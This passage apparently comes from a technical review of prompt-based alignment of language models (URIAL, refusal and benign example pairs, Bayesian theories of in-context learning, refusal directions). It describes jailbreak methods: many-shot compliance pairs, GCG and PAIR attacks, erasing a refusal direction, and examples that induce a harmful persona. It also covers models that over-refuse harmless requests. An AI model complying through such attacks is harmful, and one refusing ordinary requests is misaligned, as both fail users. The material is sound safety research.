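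With Mistral-7B, URIAL was more helpful and safer than fine-tuning. With Llama-2-70B, it was more helpful and almost as safe. Lin and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs of responses, and most were ties. URIAL won 20% of comparisons with Mistral-7B-Instruct and lost 8.9%, and it won 16.5% of comparisons with Llama-2-70b-chat and lost 8.4%.

The comparison may be unfair to the fine-tuned models, though. Lin and colleagues ran them with the system prompts their developers recommended, and acknowledge that such prompts may bias a model toward safety. Huang and colleagues later found that Llama-2-7b-chat scored 5.71 out of ten on MT-Bench without its system prompt and 4.99 with it. Some of URIAL's lead in helpfulness over the Llama-2 chat models could therefore come from the system prompts.

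The test also has no category for borderline prompts, so it can't show whether URIAL avoids over-refusal. The evidence on this point is one example in which a user asked for an original twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b-chat replied that it couldn't promote harmful activities, while the base model with URIAL offered ten ideas. Lin and colleagues didn't try attacks such as GCG or PAIR either, so the safety scores describe how the models respond to harmful requests made without such attacks.

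### Which parts of the prompt matter

Huang and colleagues divided URIAL into its format (the labels and symbols around each query and answer), its system prompt and its examples, and tried every combination on base Llama-2 models of three sizes. GPT-4o scored the responses to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests.

| Parts included | Helpfulness, 7B | Safety, 7B | Helpfulness, 70B | Safety, 70B |
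|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.68 | 1.47 | 3.11 | 1.74 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.80 | 4.43 |
| Format and examples | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.05 | 4.97 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

The examples had the largest effect. Averaged over safety and the five measures of quality, the 7B model's worst result with examples was better than the 70B model's best result without them. The examples also improved safety more than the system prompt did. Telling the 7B model not to produce harmful content brought its safety score to 3.19, while the three examples without that instruction brought it to 4.75.

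Adding the system prompt to the examples made the two smaller models safer but less helpful. On the 7B model, safety rose from 4.75 to 4.97 and helpfulness fell from 4.29 to 4.05. The 70B model improved on both, so the trade-off seems to shrink as models grow.

Huang and colleagues always removed the three examples together, so they never tested the approach's central claim, that a base model needs both kinds, by removing one kind at a time. Their results can't separate the effect of the refusal pair from that of the two benign pairs, or show how helpfulness would change if a developer kept only the refusal.

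### Is alignment mostly a matter of style?

If a thousand tokens of text can do much of what fine-tuning does, fine-tuning may change a model only slightly. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2023, after getting good results from fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and alignment training mostly teaches it which format and manner to use with people.

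Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing models token by token, and the results gave them the idea for URIAL. They had a fine-tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, answer a request, always picking its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice.

Across 1,000 requests, the base model also ranked the aligned model's top token first at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% of positions "shifted". In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The models disagreed more at the start of an answer than later.

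This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from the base model. It is weaker evidence that alignment training is superficial for safety, because the shifted tokens also include "sorry", "cannot" and other words that begin a refusal. A small share of tokens can determine whether a response is safe, since a refusal and a full answer to a harmful request may diverge at a single early token, after which the base model only has to continue what the fine-tuned model started.

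In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tried to reproduce a fine-tuned model's answers with its base model. They tested 7B versions of Llama-2 and Mistral on two sets of questions with several defensible answers, such as how to manage one's time better. Their best prompt gave the base model three example questions with the fine-tuned model's answers and a short summary of each answer, followed by the new question and a summary of the fine-tuned model's answer to it.

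Lake and colleagues measured similarity by the share of word stems that two answers had in common. On one set of questions, the closest of five answers from base Llama-2 scored 0.33 against the chat model's answer, while two answers from the chat model to the same question scored 0.34 on average. On the other set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning brings out useful behaviour the base model already has and does not extend it.

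This result is limited because the summaries give the base model a rough outline of what to say. The experiment shows that a base model can write such an answer from an outline, but a developer would have no outline unless the fine-tuned model already existed. Comparing the best of five answers with an average also favours the base model. None of the questions tested refusals.

URIAL, which has no access to the fine-tuned model's answers, did less well in the same study. It scored 4.00 and 4.34 for helpfulness on the two sets of questions, while Llama-2-7b-chat with no added prompt scored 4.78 and 4.94. The chat model's answers were about twice as long, which may have helped its scores. Lin and colleagues had found URIAL slightly ahead of the same chat model, but their test used different questions and a system prompt.

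Tests of particular skills divide more clearly. Huang and colleagues compared the standard URIAL prompt with Meta's chat models, used without a system prompt, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | URIAL, 7B | Chat model, 7B | URIAL, 70B | Chat model, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Factual knowledge (%) | 27.5 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| T-Eval | Use of software tools (0–100) | 28.0 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
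| MT-Bench | Conversation over two turns (0–10) | 3.35 | 5.71 | 5.34 | 6.31 |
| IF-Eval | Following checkable instructions (%) | 20.6 | 41.5 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

The results on knowledge fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. The base models did even better with no prompt, scoring 30.7% and 42.2%, so both methods seem to make it harder for the models to recall facts they have already learned. The scoring may exaggerate this effect, since it counts a correct answer only if it appears in the first sentence, and a polite opening can push the answer past that sentence.

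The results in the last two rows are harder to explain as differences in style. On IF-Eval, where a program can check whether the model followed instructions, the 7B chat model beat the 70B base model with URIAL by about ten points. Between the first and second turns of a conversation, the 7B model with URIAL dropped from 4.39 to 2.31, while the chat model dropped from 6.54 to 4.88. URIAL's three examples are all single exchanges, so the prompt never shows the model how to handle a follow-up question.

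Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the thousand examples from Zhou and colleagues didn't close the gap in instruction following either. The model scored 21.3% on IF-Eval, almost the same as with URIAL. Meta's chat models had far more training, which appears to have taught them to follow instructions more reliably, not just to adopt a manner of speaking. These benchmarks don't test whether a base model with URIAL would keep refusing over a long conversation.

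### Examples for the first ten tokens only

If examples mainly affect how an answer begins, a developer could remove them once the answer is under way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*. In their method, the model generates the first ten tokens with the examples in the prompt and the rest without them. To keep some of the examples' influence, the method saves the model's internal activations at the markers between request and answer and reuses them after the examples are removed. With very long answers, Llama-2-7B ran 5.45 times as fast as it did with the examples kept throughout.

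They used their own three examples and the same 1,000 requests as Lin and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge. These were the safety scores:

| Base model | No examples | Examples throughout | Examples for ten tokens | Ten tokens plus saved activations | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.05 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 2.09 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.86 | 4.09 | 4.01 | 4.37 | 5.00 |
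| Mistral-7B | 1.61 | 3.03 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 2.00 |

When the examples were removed after ten tokens, the two Llama-2 models stayed almost as safe, and Mistral-7B became considerably safer. This fits the token comparison by Lin and colleagues, in which fine-tuning also made the most difference at the beginning of an answer.

The absolute scores are less encouraging. Llama-2-7B scored 1.98 in this study with three examples, but 4.29 with URIAL in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no examples in either study, scored 2.00 in this one and 4.75 in the earlier one. The studies used different judges, which may account for part of the gap, and Liu and colleagues also wrote different examples. A developer can't assume that any three well-written examples will make a small base model as safe as URIAL appeared to.

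### Base models that already refuse

A prompted base model's safety may not come entirely from its prompt, because base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even without examples or a safety instruction. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests, adding only labels for the user and the assistant. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

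The researchers scored responses by phrase matching. They warn against relying on the exact rates because small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's responses.

These refusals may come from text written by other AI systems. ChatGPT's refusals spread across the web after its release in November 2022 and could have entered the training data of later models such as Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. A commenter on the post also points out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. A "base" model trained on such data has already had some of the training that used to come after pretraining.

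LLaMA 1 doesn't fit that explanation, because its web data predates ChatGPT and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Another commenter suggests that the label "assistant" is enough to produce refusals, because assistants in ordinary writing often decline harmful instructions, and that a model writing the lines of a "henchman" would probably refuse less often.

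This would help explain why Anthropic's prompt reduced harm even though it contained no refusals. A polite assistant is a familiar character in the training text, and that character refuses to help with crimes. It may also explain why the base models tested by Lin and colleagues scored so poorly on safety with labels alone, since those labels were "Query" and "Answer" and did not mention an assistant. However, the two studies used different models and scoring, and nobody has compared the labels directly.

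An informal test in the same discussion is consistent with this. Pythia 12B, an older base model with publicly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", without mentioning safety, it refused all of them. But many of the refusals were claims that the model didn't understand or couldn't help. The model may have turned down harmless requests in the same way, and the commenter gives no figure for those.

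## Why a few examples change behaviour, and why both kinds are needed

If a polite assistant is a familiar character in the training text, a prompt may work by indicating that this character is speaking. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that tested the written reminder, described a general version of this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They studied in-context learning as a whole and did not test refusals. Wei and colleagues later used similar reasoning to explain In-Context Defense.

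### Examples as evidence about the speaker

A document usually keeps to one subject and style. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the text so far. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's concept.

In their example, a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Few training documents look like this list, but biographies also pair names with nationalities, and the model continues that pattern.

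The probability of an output is an average over all the concepts that might lie behind the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor, the weight of each concept, follows Bayes' rule. Every concept starts with a prior weight from training. Each example multiplies that weight by the probability of the example under the concept, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A concept that makes the examples improbable therefore loses weight exponentially as examples accumulate.

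In an alignment prompt, the concept can be a kind of speaker. One speaker helps with ordinary requests but refuses to help with crimes, another refuses everything, and a third answers anything. The example pairs are evidence about which speaker is writing the responses.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that the evidence distinguishing the right concept from every other concept outweighs the confusion caused by the prompt's unusual format. The format is unusual because it puts unrelated examples next to each other, whereas in a real biography "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes right after "German". Longer examples help because they contain more evidence, in their inputs as well as their answers.

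The researchers tested the theory by training small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or lacked the concept used in the prompt. In this setting, examples could only select a behaviour the model had already learned. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, whereas order makes no difference in the simple multiplication above.

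### A model with two speakers

Wei and colleagues reduced the number of speakers to two. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where P_H is a harmful distribution, P_S is a safe one, and λ is the weight of the harmful one. Safety training makes λ small but probably never zero, because the training text contains harmful material.

Each refusal pair contains a harmful request and the response that the safe distribution makes most probable. Wei and colleagues assume that this response is more probable under the safe distribution than under the harmful one by a factor of more than e^Δ, for some positive number Δ. If Δ is 1.5, the factor is about 4.5. Each refusal pair therefore multiplies the odds of the harmful distribution by at most e^(−Δ), and after k pairs

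odds of the harmful distribution ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ).

To turn this into a number of examples, Wei and colleagues give every response a harm score between 0 and 1 and define a model's risk as its expected score on a harmful request. They show that with k refusal pairs in the prompt, the model's risk exceeds that of the purely safe distribution by at most

2e^(−kΔ) / (1 − λ).

Suppose a developer wants this excess to be no more than a small number ε. The condition 2e^(−kΔ)/(1 − λ) ≤ ε rearranges to e^(kΔ) ≥ 2/((1 − λ)ε). Taking logarithms and dividing by Δ gives

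k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ.

The same argument works for compliance pairs with the two distributions exchanged. To bring the model's risk within ε of the purely harmful distribution, it is enough for an attacker to use

k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ.

With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 1.5, the result for refusal pairs is (0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00)/1.5, or about 2.5, so three pairs are enough. For compliance pairs it is (0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00)/1.5, or about 5.5, so the attacker needs six. The difference comes entirely from the λ term, because compliance pairs must overcome initial odds of 99 to 1 against the harmful distribution. Wei and colleagues consider this consistent with their experiments, in which one or two refusal pairs often helped but attacks usually needed many more compliance pairs.

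The bound guarantees that three refusal pairs are enough, but not that they are necessary. The excess risk can't exceed the weight of the harmful distribution, which in this example is 0.01 before the prompt contains any pairs, already below the target of 0.05. The bound doesn't reflect this because the proof drops a factor of λ. An exact calculation for compliance pairs still gives six, since the safe distribution could keep a weight of 0.052 after five. The asymmetry between refusal and compliance pairs is therefore greater than the theorem suggests.

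More refusal pairs are needed when a disguise has made the model likely to comply. If the disguise in effect raised λ to 0.6, the exact calculation would require three pairs and the theorem four. However, this goes beyond what Wei and colleagues proved, because their model cannot represent a disguise.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The theorem assumes that the two distributions never change with context, so examples can alter only their weights. Under this assumption, the tenth pair counts for as much as the first, and the order and subject of the pairs don't matter.

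Results from the same paper don't fit this well. GPT-4 answered 1% of harmful requests after five compliance pairs, 46% after ten, 79% after fifteen and 81% after twenty. If these rates stand for the weight of the harmful distribution, each further five pairs should increase the log-odds by the same amount. The three increases are about 4.4, 1.5 and 0.1. The first is imprecise because it starts from only 1%, but later pairs clearly added less.

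The theory also assumes that the user's request is equally probable under both distributions, so the request provides no evidence about which distribution the model is using. Refusal pairs should then reduce the odds of compliance by the same factor however the attacker disguises the request. On Vicuna, however, two refusal pairs divided the odds of success by about 36 for the transferred GCG attack and by only 1.6 for PAIR. The theory could account for this difference if requests varied greatly in how strongly they pushed the model to comply, but it uses the same λ for every request.

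Nobody has measured Δ for these models either. The value of 1.5 is only an example, and the number of refusal pairs needed depends heavily on it. With the other numbers unchanged, the theorem requires eight pairs if Δ is 0.5 and two if it is 3. Δ also has to be a minimum over all harmful requests, so a single request for which the two distributions are similar would make it very small.

The most important limitation for a developer is that the theorem covers only harmful requests. An assistant that refuses everything fits the safe distribution as well as one that refuses only what is harmful. The risk score measures only harm, so refusing to explain how to kill a Python process doesn't raise it. Under these definitions, a prompt can never contain too many refusal pairs, and the theorem can't predict over-refusal.

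### What refusal pairs leave undecided

A third speaker makes it possible to represent over-refusal. The illustration below is the author's own, with numbers chosen for convenience and not fitted to any data. It has three hypotheses about the assistant in the prompt:

- A refuses harmful requests and answers the rest.
- B refuses everything.
- C answers everything.

Hypotheses A, B and C have prior weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A pair has a likelihood of 0.9 under a hypothesis it fits and 0.1 under one it contradicts. A refusal pair fits A and B, while a benign pair fits A and C.

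After two refusal pairs, the unscaled weights are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 for A, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for B and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.570, gives about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. Replacing one refusal pair with a benign pair leaves A at 0.486 but changes B to 0.009 and C to 0.027. Dividing by the new sum, 0.522, gives about 0.93, 0.02 and 0.05.

The last two columns of the table use the same probabilities for the model's next response. For example, a type A assistant wrongly refuses a harmless request 10% of the time.

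| Pairs in the prompt | A: refuses only harm | B: refuses everything | C: answers everything | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 34% | 18% |
| Two refusal pairs | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 10% | 21% |
| Two benign pairs | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 37% | 10% |
| One of each | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 14% | 11% |
| Two of each | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 10% | 10% |

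Two refusal pairs nearly eliminate harmful answers but make over-refusal slightly worse than it was with no examples. Two benign pairs eliminate over-refusal but make the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. Using one of each lowers both rates, though two refusal pairs are still slightly better at stopping harmful answers. A developer with room for only two examples therefore faces a trade-off, which almost disappears with four.

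Refusal pairs can't separate A from B, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. A always has six times the weight of B, however many refusal pairs the prompt contains. B gains weight only because C loses it, so B's weight can never exceed one seventh. On these assumptions, refusal pairs alone cause moderate over-refusal, and adding more doesn't make it much worse.

This doesn't explain why a single refusal pair lowered Llama-2's score on ordinary requests so sharply in *SafeDecoding*. Llama-2 rarely answers undisguised harmful requests, so C should have had little weight to begin with. Perhaps a refusal pair sometimes fits B better than it fits A, although the calculation here assumes equal likelihoods. That could happen if the refused request were only mildly objectionable or the refusal were unusually abrupt.

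The three hypotheses also omit a likely mistake, refusing anything that sounds dangerous. A refusal of a bomb-making request and a helpful answer about renewable energy both fit this rule as well as they fit A. Only an example that answers a borderline prompt would be evidence against it. URIAL's example about a detective who wants a lawful confession may provide that evidence, although Lin and colleagues never tested its effect separately.

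In two of the four models that Dai and Patel tested, benign pairs made the model less willing to answer harmful requests. This can't happen in the illustration, where benign pairs never change the ratio of A to C.

### Do real models update like this?

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how the probability of a behaviour should rise with the number of examples if a model follows Bayes' rule. The formula has separate terms for the behaviour's prior probability and for how probable each example is given that behaviour, so it can show which of the two changed during training. In small models trained on artificial text, modest fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but not how probable examples were given each behaviour.

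The researchers then compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. In Wei and colleagues' terms, training lowered λ and left Δ mostly unchanged. This would explain why a model that refuses nearly every harmful request presented without examples can still comply after a long series of compliance pairs.

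A good fit doesn't prove that models use Bayes' rule. On the artificial text, a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the full set of results slightly better than the Bayesian formula, with an average error of 0.0268 against 0.0279. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of each curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621 for the next best formula.

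*AutoElicit* (2024) describes research showing that language models violate the martingale property. This property means that, when the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner can't expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction before it sees new data. Models that violate this property are not exact Bayesian learners, so the Bayesian theory is at best an approximation of how they respond to examples.

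### Task representations inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and revises the list at each layer. Researchers can record these activations, change them or copy them from one run to another, which lets them check whether examples in the prompt leave something like an inferred rule inside the model.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct next word is "Yellow". They first replaced the last word with an unrelated one, such as "Plum", and recorded the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the recorded activations at the arrow. The second prompt contained no examples, so any information about the task had to come from those activations.

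The researchers tried this on 18 simple tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The inserted activations, which they call a task vector, preserved 80–90% of the models' accuracy with the full examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was 10–20% of that level. In another test, the prompt had examples of one task while the task vector came from a second task, and the model performed the second task 77–95% of the time.

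Task vectors may also explain part of the result from Liu and colleagues, who removed the examples after ten tokens but reused the saved activations. However, Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers, while a refusal is a whole response that depends on the request. They also didn't explain how the vector forms. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but says the mechanism is still poorly understood. If the conjecture holds for alignment prompts, refusal and benign pairs would both contribute to a single representation, and the balance between them would matter.

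### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal itself in the activations. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged its activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the response. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector,

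r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They calculated this vector at several positions and layers and kept the one, r, that controlled refusal best. To test r, they removed its direction from the model's activations x by computing x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In other runs, they added r to the activations, giving x + r.

The result was similar in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them once the direction was erased. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

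In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. But adding any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

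The yoga reply resembles hypothesis B, since the model refuses whatever the user asks. Hypothesis A also requires the model to recognise harm, which seems to involve a different part of its activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding a harmfulness direction makes models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgment. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. Across four models, however, refusal depended specifically on harm in only two, and the evidence for one of those was correlational.

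Refusal pairs could therefore shift the model's response bias, improve its discriminability, or both. Arditi and colleagues edited activations and did not test refusal pairs, so their results don't settle this. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, offer some evidence from LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. They asked the model whether it would refuse each query and compared its answers under different defences. Safety reminders, which they define to include examples, raised the probability of refusal for both harmful and harmless queries without necessarily widening the gap between them.

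The model's actual responses were less discouraging. On one set of queries, examples raised the share of harmful queries that the 13B version blocked from 10% to 25% and lowered the share of harmless ones that it answered from 97% to 96%. On a second set, with more misleading harmless queries, the share blocked rose from 30% to 52% and the share answered fell from 96% to 92%. A general shift toward refusal can add few refusals of harmless queries if most of them are far from the point at which the model would refuse.

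### Examples as evidence, edits as changed priors

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine examples and direct edits to activations in one formula. For a behaviour that a model either shows or doesn't, they write

log odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial tendency, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of their evidence. The number m is how far the researchers push the activations in the direction associated with the behaviour, and a is the effect of each unit of that push. The push adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior.

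In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, each example adds the same amount of evidence, which corresponds to an exponent α of zero. A positive α makes later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, four examples would provide only twice as much evidence as one.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one. Each example paired a question about whether the model would make a given statement with the yes-or-no answer that fitted the persona. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. The quick change took fewer examples when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward the persona, and more when they pushed them away from it. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at push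 strengths that weren't used to fit the formula.

The formula has limits. Very strong edits had irregular effects, and in some models, including Phi-4-mini, edits had no clear effect. The formula also covers only two alternatives at a time, so it could describe a shift between complying and refusing, but not whether the new refusals come from hypothesis A or B.

In 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed on the forum LessWrong that a model can infer a whole character from the examples in its prompt. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as being born in Austria near the German border. After about six of these, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten it did so consistently, and its alignment score on unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to 53 out of 100. None of the examples contained a political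 or ethical opinion, so the model must have drawn the opinions in its answers from what it already associated with Hitler. Adding ordinary answers from an AI assistant slowed the change.

The researchers also mixed equal numbers of both kinds of answer and put a tag around the Hitler facts. The model then adopted the persona when the final question had the tag and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it didn't. A model can therefore infer a conditional rule from two kinds of example, as hypothesis A requires. The cue is harder to detect in an alignment prompt because the model has to judge whether a request is harmful.

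The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can evoke a persona only if the training text already contains a coherent one. Similarly, Xie and colleagues' small models failed on concepts that were not in their training data.

Training can also make a prior too strong for examples to change. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, the researchers tried to undo the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. These recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. Refusal pairs may have a similarly weak effect on a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

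## What models infer from mixed examples

If a prompt shows an assistant answering both ordinary and harmful requests, a model could infer that the assistant helps with anything, or it could treat the ordinary answers as what any assistant would write. Dai and Patel tested this on four safety-trained models by mixing benign pairs with compliance pairs and then sending a harmful request. Their study included no refusal pairs, so it shows the effect of benign pairs alongside examples that encourage harm, but not alongside the refusals a developer would write.

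### Three hypotheses about compliance

Dai and Patel write N_b for the number of benign pairs and N_h for the number of compliance pairs, and compare three hypotheses:

- Total count: the model learns that the assistant complies, whatever the request. Only N_b + N_h matters.
- Harmful count: the model already answers ordinary requests, so benign pairs tell it nothing new. Only N_h matters.
- Joint count: both numbers matter, each in its own way. Benign pairs might make the model more cooperative in general and so more willing to answer harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification. Or they might strengthen the character of a helpful and harmless assistant and so make it less willing, which they call dilution.

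The benign requests came mainly from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the responses in both the benign and the compliance pairs. The researchers sent each of the 1,404 harmful test requests twice, with different random examples, and a judging model, WildGuard, classified the responses as refusals or non-refusals. The benign pairs came first and the compliance pairs last, except when the researchers tested the effect of order.

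In the first experiment, the researchers fixed the total number of example pairs at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the share of compliance pairs from none to all. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance changed significantly at every total, generally rising with the share of compliance pairs, so it did not depend on the total alone. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance changed very little, although the differences were significant at four of the six totals.

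That rules out the total-count hypothesis for at least three of the models. To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of compliance pairs at 8, 16 or 32, added benign pairs, and fitted a logistic regression to the results:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of benign pairs. A value of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification and a negative value means dilution. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of N_b + 1 has the same effect, so the first few benign pairs matter most.

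The last column of the table gives the effect of 32 benign pairs, calculated from β₂. If the logarithms are natural, 32 pairs multiply the odds of compliance by 33^β₂.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.96 |
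| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | 1.12 |

If a set of compliance pairs made a model answer 40% of harmful requests, 32 benign pairs would lower that to about 26% in Llama and 25% in Gemma, and raise it to about 43% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Distance from the final request doesn't explain the drop in Llama and Gemma. The benign pairs came before the compliance pairs, so adding more of them didn't move the compliance pairs further away.

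Dai and Patel also tested benign requests on sensitive subjects from OR-Bench and harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. With both sets, compliance in the three susceptible models again rose with the share of compliance pairs, which suggests that these models respond to whether a request is harmful and not just to its topic or wording. But Dai and Patel report these checks only for fixed totals, so the evidence for dilution comes from UltraChat requests.

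### How the results compare with the theory

Wei and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe distribution, both of which can produce answers to ordinary questions. If both are equally likely to produce the answer in a benign pair, that pair leaves their weights unchanged. This is the harmful-count hypothesis, and OLMo's behavior is consistent with it.

In the illustration with three kinds of assistant, benign pairs reduce only the weight on the assistant that refuses everything, so harmful compliance can rise slightly. GPT-OSS-20B's results fit that pattern, but the drops in harmful compliance for Llama and Gemma fit neither account.

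One result for Llama is especially hard to reconcile with either account. With 48 benign pairs and 16 compliance pairs in the prompt, it answered about 23% of harmful requests, compared with about 34% with no examples, a drop of 10.5 percentage points. Under both accounts, the 16 compliance pairs should raise the rate, and benign pairs cannot bring it below its starting point. When the researchers shuffled the same mixture, the rate was even lower, at 15.8%.

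A small change to the assumptions would allow dilution. In Llama, 32 benign pairs lower the log odds of compliance by about 0.62, or about 0.02 per pair on average. A benign exchange would therefore need to be only about 2% more probable from an assistant that refuses harmful requests than from one that answers everything. The difference could come from the requests, since a transcript in which an assistant helps with crimes probably contains fewer ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that both distributions make a request equally probable. Dropping that assumption would explain how dilution can happen, but not why it happened in only two of the four models.

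Dai and Patel's explanation is that benign pairs reinforce a helpful and harmless persona. This agrees with *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from models' activations in *The Assistant Axis*. They compared three open models acting as their usual selves with the same models playing 275 other roles, and found a direction in the activations that separates the two. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end of this direction, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away from it. The further a model was from the Assistant end in one turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in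 the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

Benign pairs look much like the ordinary tasks that kept these models in character. However, Lu and colleagues also found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest user message rather than on its previous position. In Dai and Patel's tests, the latest message was always the harmful request, so it isn't clear how much the benign pairs before it could help keep the model in character.

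### The effect of training stage

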